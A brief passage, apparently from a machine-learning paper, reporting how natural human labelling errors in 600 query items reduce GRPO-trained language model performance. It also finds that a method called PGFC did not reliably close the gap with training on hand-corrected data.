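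This is rare direct evidence of how much natural human errors harm a language model's performance, because only the corrections differed. The loss is moderate for a dataset with more wrong items than right ones. Some of the faulty queries may have been inactive labels, and others may have returned the right result despite their flaws. The loss is measured against training on corrected data, so a model could lose 12 points and still be better than its starting policy.

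PGFC did not reliably reduce the loss here either, and models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data. On GPT-OSS-120B, PGFC did significantly worse than ordinary GRPO with the same faulty items. Correcting the 600 items by hand helped all five models.
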